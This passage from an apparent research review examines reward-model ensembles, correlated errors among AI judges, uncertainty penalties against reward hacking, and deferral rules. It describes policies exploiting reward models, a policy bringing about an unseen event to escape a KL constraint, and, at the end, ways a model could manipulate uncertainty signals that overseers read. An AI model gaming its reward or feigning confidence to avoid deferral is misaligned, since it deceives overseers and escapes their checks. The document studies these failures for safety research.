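Best-of-n keeps an extreme answer rather than the typical one that variance describes. Let K be the number of answers drawn, and let z₁, …, z_K be the errors in their mean scores. Afrin and Shihab assume that these errors are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that for some number v and every λ, the average of e^(λz) is at most e^(λ²v/2). Roughly, large errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. If the errors are normal, v is their variance.

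The bound then takes three steps. For positive λ, e raised to λ times the largest error is at most the sum of all K terms e^(λz), which averages at most K e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. The λ that makes this smallest is √(2 log K/v), and substituting it gives

expected overstatement of the selected answer ≤ √(2v log K)

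plus the average offset for the prompt, if there is one. The logarithm is the natural one. With s = 1 and normal errors, the bound works out as follows for a search of 32 answers and for one of 12,500, the largest that Coste and colleagues ran:

| Ensemble | v | Bound for K = 32 | Bound for K = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 member | 1 | 2.63 | 4.34 |
| 100 independent members | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
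| 10 members, r = 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.95 | 3.22 |
| 100 members, r = 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.87 | 3.09 |

Going from ten correlated members to a hundred lowers the bound by about 4%. Shared error accounts for 0.5 of the 0.505 that remains in the last row. If the errors are normally distributed, the selected answer's overstatement divides in the same proportion, so about 99% of it comes from shared error, which does not show up as disagreement.

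These figures are upper bounds. In simulations with normal errors, covering 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and search size, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. An overrated answer may still be the best one available, so overstatement is not necessarily harmful. Afrin and Shihab bound the loss in true quality, compared with the best answer in the search, by 2√(2v log K), and the simulated losses never exceeded 12% of this bound.

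The sub-Gaussian assumption is the weak point. Suppose again that one answer in a thousand resembles C, with a shared error of 2, and that the others have no shared error. The variance of this error is only 0.004. Using that as v gives a bound of 0.26 for a search of 4,000 answers, but such a search almost always includes a C-like answer, so the largest error averages nearly 2. The theorem still holds, because errors this lopsided satisfy the assumption only if v is about 0.29, about seventy times their variance, and the bound is then about 2.2. But an engineer who estimated the variance from a few hundred ordinary answers would probably have seen no C-like answer.

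Reinforcement learning makes the assumption even less likely to hold, because each update changes which answers the policy produces. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, as long as the same limit on errors holds after every step. They do not claim that this limit holds while a policy trains against the ensemble.

### A test of six combination rules

If shared error dominates, the choice between the mean, the minimum and a penalty should matter little. Afrin and Shihab tested this on GSM8K math problems. A small model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models scored them. The researchers compared six ways of choosing a solution on 120 test problems, and set any adjustable weights on separate problems.

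| Rule | Problems with a correct solution selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 of 120 |
| CARE | 11 of 120 |
| Plain mean | 12 of 120 |
| Minimum | 13 of 120 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 of 120 |
| Weights based on error covariance | 13 of 120 |

A perfect selector would have found a correct solution for 44 of the problems. The penalty beat the mean by one problem, or 0.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 4.2). The benefit of using an ensemble at all was clearer, with the five judges together beating the average single judge by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

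This is a weak test of small differences because only about 3% of the generator's solutions were correct and it used only one task. It rules out a large benefit from the penalty in this setting but provides little evidence about a modest one.

An earlier audit by the same researchers used a separate reward model as the standard of quality. Four judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, although noise in the standard may have lowered that figure. Using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement in the selected answer's score by 33% with one generator and 46% with another, but it reduced the loss in quality relative to the best available answer by only 10% and 16%.

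### Where shared errors come from

Common pretraining is one source of shared errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with pretraining seeds showed. Even separately pretrained models have usually been trained on much of the same text, including the same misconceptions.

Preference labels are another source of shared error, since every member learns the annotators' leanings. Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators makes these leanings harder to notice. The members' individual errors come largely from chance variation in a limited sample, so they shrink as the data grow, but the shared error stays as large as before. Disagreement therefore falls and r rises towards 1.

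Members can also make the same error because they extrapolate in similar ways. On inputs unlike its training data, each reward model has to extend some pattern from that data, and models with similar architectures and training methods tend to extend similar patterns.

Tests with known answers suggest that many models can give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When errors favor the same answer like this, adding more models' votes makes that answer look better supported.

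### How far real judges' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no connection between them has been announced.

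Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust their measure of similarity for accuracy, since two models that are usually right will often agree for that reason alone. They compute the probability that two models choose the same option, subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divide by the largest value that difference could take. The result is 0 for independent models and rises as their mistakes become more alike. On this measure too, the mistakes of more capable models were more similar.

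They also had nine models judge written answers without seeing the solutions. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Developers often build a policy and its reward models from similar models, so the mistakes the policy naturally makes may be the ones its reward models are least likely to catch.

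Three studies convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A judge was counted as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges pick the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check claims about products in an online catalogue.

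| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 5.3 |
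| Scarinci and colleagues: seven models, three prompts each | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The last column shows the most a panel could be worth if we kept adding judges with the same average correlation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a much larger panel of 32 models on tasks like Kohli's and found an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23, confirming that the ceiling is low. Averaging all 32 judges left 34 to 44% of the variance in their errors, compared with about 3% if their errors had been independent.

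In Kohli's data, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong label. A penalty based on disagreement would have been zero for all 29.

Difficult questions might explain part of this, since every judge is more likely to fail on them. Kohli simulated independent judges whose accuracy varied with how much the human annotators disagreed about an item. The simulated panel reached about 94% accuracy, while the real panel reached 72%. Difficulty accounted for only 7 to 14% of that gap, depending on how finely Kohli graded it. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, on two datasets. The correlation among frontier judges barely changed on one and fell slightly on the other.

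Faulty reference labels are a more serious worry, especially for the best judges. Suppose 3% of the labels in a test are wrong, and three judges get all of those items right and make their real mistakes independently. If each judge matches the labels 92% of the time, their apparent errors will still correlate at about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and saw little change, but they did this for the open models, which made enough errors that a few bad labels mattered less. The 0.56 correlation among the frontier judges may therefore overstate how many real mistakes they share. Kohli's results may have a similar problem, because a third of the items came from those that divided the annotators most, and disagreeing with the majority on such items is not always a mistake.

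All of these figures describe errors on fixed sets of items, and none of the judges evaluated outputs from a policy that had learned to score well. Optimization favours answers that the whole panel overrates, so the errors a policy ends up exploiting could well be more correlated than the table suggests.

### What diversity buys

Members of a more diverse ensemble are less likely to all share an error. Suppose five related reward models all overrate long lists, and an engineer replaces one with a model that doesn't. The models now disagree about long lists, so the mean score overrates them less and an uncertainty penalty can lower it further. How much this helps depends on where the new model comes from.

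In Scarinci and colleagues' panel, errors correlated at 0.53 between configurations of the same model and at 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, and one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time. The full panel reached about 95%, three points above its best single member. This comparison is somewhat biased in the panel's favour. When the panel's vote matched the label from the original data generator, the researchers accepted that label without human review, and 89% of the reference labels were set this way. An expert later checked 400 of these labels and overturned 3%, but none of the 100 on which the panel had been unanimous. Unanimity was much better evidence here than in Kohli's experiment, probably because deciding whether a product description mentions a colour seldom requires interpretation.

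Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.42 among frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between frontier and open models, the correlation was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier ones therefore doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly better than the six frontier models alone (90.0%) but worse than the three most accurate models (93.3%). The more independent judges were also less accurate in this case, which partly cancelled the benefit of adding them.

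Choosing a panel's models carefully can sometimes improve both its accuracy and the diversity of its errors. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their measure of error diversity rose by 25 to 56%. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate but duplicated the errors of other strong models, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower.

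On other tasks, the panel did worse than its best member. In the Colombian law benchmark, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. On one of Kohli's datasets, nine judges together reached 77.7%, while the best of them reached 84.2%. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose members err independently, even when the weights were derived from the correct answers.

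The average correlation can also be a misleading measure of safety. Hossain and colleagues simulated failures confined to a subgroup of judges and found that the average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. An engineer who chooses a panel to maximize its effective number might miss a blind spot shared by just enough members to decide the vote. If all available models share an error, every panel chosen from them will share it too.

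### Using disagreement to search for errors

So far disagreement has served as a penalty on the policy's reward. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduce Adv-RM, which uses disagreement to find a reward model's mistakes before the policy does and then trains the reward model to avoid them. The method is based on their finding that mild disagreement was mostly noise, while extreme disagreement usually meant that something was wrong with the answer. Measured against a gold reward model, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among answers produced specifically to cause disagreement.

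The method needs a target reward model, with score R₁, and a second one, with score R₂. An attacking policy learns by reinforcement learning to maximize

R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ stays above the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The coefficient λ is usually greater than 1, and the researchers tried 8, 10 and 12, which makes a low R₂ the main goal. This matters because two reward models might both rate an answer highly and differ only over how highly. The researchers keep the attacks whose score gap is far outside the normal range, pair each with a good ordinary answer, and label the ordinary answer as preferred. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

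The attacks exposed crude weaknesses in reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward accepted answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed that the attacking answer was worse than the one it had outscored in 100% of the sampled cases for the Skywork model, 83% for the 70B model and 79% for the 340B model. When Llama 405B was the judge, it confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model, perhaps because some of them also worked on it.

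With human preference data, retraining on these examples let policies improve for two to three times as many steps before quality declined as they did with a conventional reward model. In the synthetic test, the peak gold score rose only slightly, so the gain was mainly in stability. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

The decomposition shows which errors such a search can find. Writing each score as quality plus shared error plus individual error gives

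R₁ − λR₂ = (1 − λ)(q + c) + u₁ − λu₂

If λ is 1, the shared error cancels, so the attacker gains nothing by increasing it. If λ is greater than 1, the shared error has a negative coefficient, so the search moves away from answers that both models overrate. When λ is 10, output B, with scores of 5 and 0, gives the attacker a reward of 5, while output C, with scores of 2.0 and 2.1, gives −19. The attacker therefore learns to avoid C, even though C is more dangerous for an ensemble.

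The experiments fit this account. Attacks on one Nemotron reward model did not work on the other, as expected if the errors were specific to each model. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly. When the attack fails after two rounds, it can no longer find answers that the target rates highly and the second model rates very low. Answers that both models wrongly rate highly could be as common as before, and finding them requires a judgement of quality from outside the two models.

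## Would a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty close the gap?

A better estimate of epistemic uncertainty would catch errors from missing data, but not errors from biased labels. Related reward models can agree on an output's score even when the data barely constrain it. An ideal estimate would instead account for every scoring rule that fits the data. If a substantial share of those rules gave the output a low score, the estimate would be high and so would the penalty.

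### A proof for idealized networks

The strongest argument that a better estimate would be enough comes from work on *adversarial examples* in image classification. These are inputs designed to make a network give a confident wrong answer, much as a policy's output can earn a high score it doesn't deserve. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that an idealized Bayesian neural network has none.

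A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. Training data narrow this distribution, and the network's prediction is an average over the settings that remain plausible. Gal and Smith define epistemic uncertainty at an input x as the mutual information between the weights ω and the label y:

I(ω, y | D, x) = H[y | x, D] − E[H[y | x, ω]]

D is the training data, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The second is the entropy that would remain, on average, if we knew the right weights. For example, the averaged prediction for a picture might be 50% cat and 50% dog. If every plausible setting of the weights gives 50%, both terms are 0.69 nats and the mutual information is zero. The picture itself is ambiguous, so more training data would not help. If half the settings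 give 100% cat and the other half give 100% dog, the second term is zero and the mutual information is 0.69 nats.

The definition of an adversarial example covers inputs far from the training data that the network still classifies confidently, and small changes to a confidently classified input that move it to a different class, again with confidence. With two classes, "confidently" means with a predicted probability above 1 − ε or below ε, for some small ε such as 0.1.

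The theorem has two main conditions:

- The network gives every training example its correct label with certainty, and its architecture ignores any transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as shifting a picture sideways.
- Epistemic uncertainty exceeds H(ε) everywhere except in small neighbourhoods around the training examples and their transformed copies. For ε = 0.1, H(ε) is about 0.33 nats.

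Gal and Smith also assume that the network's output varies continuously with its input and that no training input has two conflicting labels. By continuity, each training example has a neighbourhood in which the prediction stays within ε of that example's label, so the network classifies every input there confidently and correctly. Everywhere else, the mutual information exceeds H(ε). The entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so the predicted probability must lie between ε and 1 − ε, which is too uncertain for the network to be confidently wrong.

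Without the requirement about transformations, a network could satisfy the theorem by being unsure about everything except near-copies of its training examples. Gal and Smith illustrate the requirement with two concentric spheres, each forming one class. A network that ignores rotations needs only one training point from each sphere to classify both spheres correctly.

They also tested the idea on a small network and synthetic images of handwritten digits. They approximated the ideal with a Bayesian network trained using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is accurate but too slow for large datasets. An attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.2 changed the predicted label 97% of the time on an ordinary network and 32% of the time on the Bayesian one. The attack on the Bayesian network did little better than random noise of the same size, which changed the label 23% of the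 time.

If a reward model had the same property, a policy could not find an output that the reward model confidently overrated. But Gal and Smith point out that they have not shown such an idealized network exists. The proof also assumes that the training labels are correct. Later work found inputs that practical Bayesian networks misclassified with no more uncertainty than they showed on ordinary inputs.

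### Three gaps between the theorem and a real reward model

One gap comes from *approximate inference*. Nobody can compute the exact distribution over the weights of a large network, so engineers use methods that need less computation but miss some plausible weight settings. Gal and Smith examined one such method, dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network and measuring how much its predictions vary. They found that it left "holes", areas far from the training data where the estimated uncertainty was too low.

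They found these holes by laying a grid over a two-dimensional map of digit images, measuring the network's uncertainty at each point, and keeping the confident points farthest from the training data. Some of the resulting images were garbage that the network classified with high probability. The search needed only the network's reported uncertainty, not access to its internals. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes, so better inference helps with this gap.

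Another gap is a *wrong model class*, the model inadequacy described earlier. Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, but the reward model can only represent a straight line. If all the training answers are shorter than 300 words, a line fits them perfectly. As data accumulate, the distribution over possible slopes narrows, and the model becomes more certain that a 600-word answer deserves a high score. Exact inference would not help, because a straight line cannot turn down after 300 words. A more flexible model would help, because some of the curves that fit the data would turn down and others would not, leaving the model uncertain about the 600-word answer.

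The last gap is *biased labels*, and neither better inference nor a more flexible model closes it.

### Near-certainty from biased raters

Suppose raters compare two types of answer 10,000 times and prefer the worse type in 60% of the comparisons, perhaps because it sounds more authoritative. A Bayesian model that starts with no opinion about this rate ends with a posterior mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of

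√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,003) ≈ 0.005

The preference rate is about 20 standard deviations from an even split, so the model assigns a probability near 1 to raters favouring the worse type. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference rate of 60% corresponds to a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. An uncertainty penalty would need a coefficient of about 20 to reverse the ranking, or about 200 with a million comparisons.

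The mutual information for the next comparison is only about 0.00005 nats, out of a total entropy of 0.67 nats. Almost all the remaining unpredictability is ordinary disagreement among raters, which a penalty on epistemic uncertainty is supposed to exclude.

The model has correctly estimated how often raters choose each type, and its standard deviation correctly describes how far off that estimate could be, so it would be odd to call this a failure of uncertainty estimation. The developer wanted to know which type is better, but the comparisons measured how often raters choose each one.

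A defender of better estimates could reply that a good Bayesian would allow for biased raters. The model could treat the measured score difference as the true difference in quality plus a bias. Suppose its priors for both are normal with mean zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the true difference and 0.5 for the bias. After the 10,000 comparisons, its estimate of the true difference is 0.32 in favour of the worse type, with a standard deviation of 0.45. It now assigns a 77% probability, instead of near-certainty, to this type being better.

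This estimate is more realistic, but the extra uncertainty comes from an assumption. More comparisons of the same kind would not reduce the 0.45, because they only measure the sum of quality and bias. This is an example of the identification limit from the previous section. If the model assumed the same possible bias for every kind of answer, the extra penalty would be about the same for all of them and would barely change their ranking. To penalize answers more where raters are likely to be biased, a developer would need to learn where that is from something other than their ratings.

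### Evidence from learned simulators

Robotics provides a cleaner test of how much a better uncertainty estimate helps when labels are not biased. In *offline model-based reinforcement learning*, researchers record a robot's movements and train a network to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. They then train a policy inside this learned simulator, without further contact with the real environment. The policy can exploit the simulator's mistakes much as a language model exploits a reward model's. But the training labels are the states that actually followed. When the real environment is a physics program, researchers can also replay the policy's actions there and measure the learned simulator's true error.

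Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the predicted reward r with

r − λu

where u is an estimate of the simulator's error for a given state and action. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough to convert errors in predicted states into lost reward, a policy's penalized return in the simulator is a lower bound on its true return. For the policy π̂ that maximizes the penalized return, this gives

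true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − 2λε(π), for every policy π

where ε(π) is the total estimated error that π accumulates in the simulator, with later steps discounted. The argument takes three steps. The true return of π̂ is at least its penalized return. That is at least the penalized return of π, because π̂ is the maximizer. The penalized return of π equals its simulated return minus λε(π), and the simulated return can understate the true one by at most another λε(π). The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the simulator is reliable.

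This guarantee depends on u being large enough everywhere. In practice, Yu and colleagues use the largest noise level that any member of an ensemble predicts, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. To see how much a better estimate could help, they trained policies with the simulator's true prediction error as the penalty. The table shows average returns for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In the jumping task, the policy had to learn to jump from recordings of running.

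| Penalty | Running, mixed data | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 6,406 | 4,017 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | 3,819 |

Using the true error instead of MOPO's estimate raised the return by 9% on the running task and lowered it by 5% on the jumping task. Having some penalty mattered far more for jumping, where runs without one varied enormously and often failed. The true error may have helped so little partly because the penalty counts every mistake about the next state, including mistakes that hardly affect the reward. When labels record what really happened, a rough estimate can evidently provide most of the benefit.

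An estimate that works on ordinary data might still fail on data that a policy has selected. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested both cases in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They first measured how well several penalties ranked the simulator's errors on recordings from other policies. They then trained policies in the simulator without a penalty, chose those whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the true environment.

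On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the true error was 0.82 on the recordings and 0.61 on the exploiting policies' data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it was 0.79 on both. For MOPO's penalty, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.58 on HalfCheetah and changed little on Hopper (0.71 and 0.73). Exploitation can thus considerably weaken an uncertainty estimate's correlation with true error, though it doesn't always.

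Even these figures may be too favourable. Lu and colleagues trained the policies without an uncertainty penalty, so training did not discourage high uncertainty. Training against the penalty would favour errors that the estimate misses, which could lower the correlation on the policy's outputs. The largest errors were also hard to isolate. When Lu and colleagues used the ensemble's standard deviation to detect the worst 1% of errors, its average precision was 0.25. That is far better than the 0.01 expected by chance, but it means that most alarms were false at many thresholds.

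### How heavy should the penalty be?

Even a good estimate has to be converted into a penalty of the right size. *Offline Robotic World Model* (2025) shows how narrow the range of useful sizes can be. Li, Krause and Hutter trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside a simulator learned from recorded movements. The uncertainty estimate came from an ensemble of five predictors.

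With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the learned simulator but often collided with things or failed to walk under the real dynamics. With λ at 2.0 or more, the robot stood still or made small, ineffective movements. A value of 1.0 worked, but the paper lists the need for careful, task-specific tuning among the method's limitations.

The simulated reward was high for the policies that failed, so it could not have revealed the right value. The researchers had to test the policies outside the learned simulator. Yu and colleagues likewise chose λ by comparing final performance in the environment. Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on twelve datasets and found values of λ from 0.21 to 39, partly because the best type of penalty also varied. In all these studies, the uncertainty penalty worked partly because researchers tuned it using measurements of true performance.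 A developer tuning λ for a language model would need a similar measurement of quality.

A penalty can also keep a policy from finding out that an uncertain option is good. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The recorded data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the policy always pulls that arm, while without one it tries the unknown arm and then keeps the better of the two. Trying the unknown arm loses a little if that arm is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

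Their method, NEUBAY, applies this idea to robots. It trains a policy with memory to do well on average across 100 learned simulators, with no deduction for uncertainty. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on twelve standard locomotion datasets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The best method that uses explicit conservatism averaged 83.6. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed its average, while a large one cut it to 57.4. But on one of the Hopper datasets, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

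NEUBAY still uses an uncertainty estimate, because it ends a simulated run when the simulators disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It also relies on feedback after training. The policy can recover from a bad guess about the unknown arm because it receives the actual payout. A language model trained against a reward model receives only another score from that reward model, so it can't correct a bad guess in the same way.

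### Better estimates for language reward models

Standard methods may also fail to produce a useful estimate for language reward models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble whose members had different resamples of the data and different starting weights in their final layer. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its estimated epistemic uncertainty correlated only weakly with its errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which new comparisons to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

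A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence is only weakly related to its errors. A model that gives its preferred answer a 70% probability in every comparison, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for identifying the 30% of comparisons it gets wrong, and an uncertainty penalty needs that information.

Since then, researchers have tried estimates that don't depend on an ensemble. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how unusual an answer looks to the reward model. They train the reward model to compress each answer into a short internal representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. They then record the mean μ and covariance Σ of these representations for answers written before reinforcement learning, and penalize a new answer with representation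 s in proportion to

√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. A deviation of 2 counts as 4 where the usual spread is 0.5 and as 1 where the spread is 2.

Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were much farther from the original distribution than normal answers. Policies trained with the new method also compared well with those trained on ensembles. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred a Llama2-7B policy trained with the new method in 50% of comparisons, preferred one trained with a variance penalty in 16%, and rated the rest as ties.

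Most of this advantage seems to come from the compressed reward model rather than the distance penalty. Miao and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the penalty, both using the compressed reward model. The policy with the penalty won 28% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 24%. The penalty helped more on prompts that test harmlessness, with 39% wins and 16% losses. GPT-4 also decided which answers counted as exploits, so an exploit that fooled it would have been classed as a normal answer and might have counted as a win.

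One limit of the method, which Miao and colleagues report, is that exploits did not stand out as outliers in the representations of a standard reward model. The method's assumptions suggest two more. The penalty can discourage a novel answer that is better but lies far from the original distribution, much as a KL penalty can. The compression also keeps whatever predicts the raters' choices, so if raters favour a confident tone, the reward model learns to favour it too, and a confident but wrong answer may not stand out as an outlier.

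Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's predictions into intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of an answer's reward, and they use the middle one as the score. They set the interval's width with held-out labelled examples. For each example, they count how many neighbouring quantile intervals they must join to cover the true label. With 999 examples and a target of 90%, they take the 900th smallest count and join that many intervals for each new answer. When they train the policy, they give answers with wide intervals less influence on its updates.

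The guarantee follows from a symmetry argument. If the new answer comes from the same source as the 999 examples, its count is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls in the first 900 90% of the time. The new answer and the examples must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Pan and colleagues state this as an assumption of their theorem. They report that their method reduced reward hacking on three preference datasets compared with standard training.

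Optimization breaks exchangeability, even when it only means selecting the highest-scoring answer from a fixed policy. Suppose each interval has an independent 10% chance of missing the true reward. Among 16 answers, the chance of at least one miss is about 81%, and choosing the highest score favours answers whose reward the model has overestimated. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem by moving the policy away from the answers used to set the intervals' width. The guarantee also applies only to the reward recorded in the labels. If the labels are biased, the intervals can cover 90% of them and still exclude an answer's true quality.

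The unified formula described earlier is no safer, because it takes the uncertainty estimate as given. A distance penalty is least vulnerable to changes in the policy's outputs, because it grows as those outputs become unfamiliar.

### When the Bayesian answer is right and the constraint still fails

Another response to an unreliable reward is to keep the policy close to a model of what a trusted human would do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can fail even if the model of the human is an ideal Bayesian one. The argument is about the KL penalty described earlier, with a Bayesian imitator as the starting policy.

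A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many candidate models of the human, weighted by how plausible each one is. If one candidate has weight w, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the candidate gives it. A policy that copies the candidate exactly therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most log(1/w), however long it acts. For a weight of one in a thousand, this bound is 6.9 nats in total, less than the 8.4 nats for a best-of-12,500 search.

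One candidate model is "the human behaves normally until a certain event that has never happened, and then does whatever earns the most reward". It predicts all the recorded behaviour as well as the true model does, so the data can't lower its weight relative to the true model, and its weight depends on the imitator's prior assumptions. Cohen and colleagues use algorithmic information theory, in which hypotheses with short descriptions get more weight, and a simple event followed by simple behaviour can have a short description. A capable policy could bring about the event and then maximize the flawed reward while incurring only a small KL penalty.

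The imitator is right to spread its predictions widely after such an event, because it has no examples of what the human would do next. But a KL penalty is smaller for actions to which the imitator gives more probability, so the imitator's uncertainty gives the policy more freedom in exactly the situations where nobody knows what the human would do. An uncertainty penalty on the reward would instead reduce the policy's freedom in those situations.

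Cohen and colleagues think current systems are too weak to fully show this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the formal result is plausibly relevant in practice. The argument also depends on how the imitator assigns its prior weights, and nobody has shown that trained language models assign them the same way.

One proposal is to replace "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Under this rule, the system gives an action only the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns to it, and asks the human for help when the models disagree. This resembles taking the minimum over an ensemble, and it also fails if every plausible model is wrong about the human in the same way. The proposal remains theoretical, and it requires a human who is available to answer and a system that reports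 its doubts to that human unaltered.

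## When would a model gain by appearing less uncertain than it is?

A model gains by appearing less uncertain than it is when a low uncertainty signal lets it act alone, and acting alone is worth more to it than reporting honestly. This can happen under a *deferral rule*, which lets a model act if its uncertainty signal is below a threshold and otherwise hands the decision to a human or another system. *ReDAct* (2026) applies such a rule to software agents. A small, cheap language model proposes each step, and the agent computes an uncertainty score for the proposal. If the score is below the threshold, the agent takes the step. Otherwise, a larger, more expensive model works out the step from scratch.

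The right threshold for letting the model act depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct action is worth 1 to the overseer, a wrong one is worth −1, and handing the task over is worth 0.6. If the model has a chance p of being right, letting it act is worth 2p − 1 on average. This exceeds 0.6 when p is above 0.8, so the overseer should let the model act only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

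A fixed threshold is a simplification, because the value of deferring to an expert varies by task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the best rule defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus whatever is lost by asking. If the expert would probably fail too, deferring may be a waste even when the model is very uncertain.

### The signals an overseer can read

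The overseer can't observe p, so the rule has to use an uncertainty signal. The main candidates differ in who computes them and in how the model's choices could affect them.

| Signal | Who computes it | How the model's choices could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, as a number or in words such as "probably" | The model, as part of its answer | Directly, since it can write any number |
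| Token probabilities | The overseer, from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote | Through the choice of answer and wording |
| Agreement of repeated samples | The overseer, by asking the same question several times | By settling on one guess and giving it every time |
| Readout of internal activations | The overseer, with a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states | Only by changing the internal processing that the classifier reads |
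| Disagreement in an ensemble | Separate reward models or judges that score the output | By producing an output that all of them overrate |

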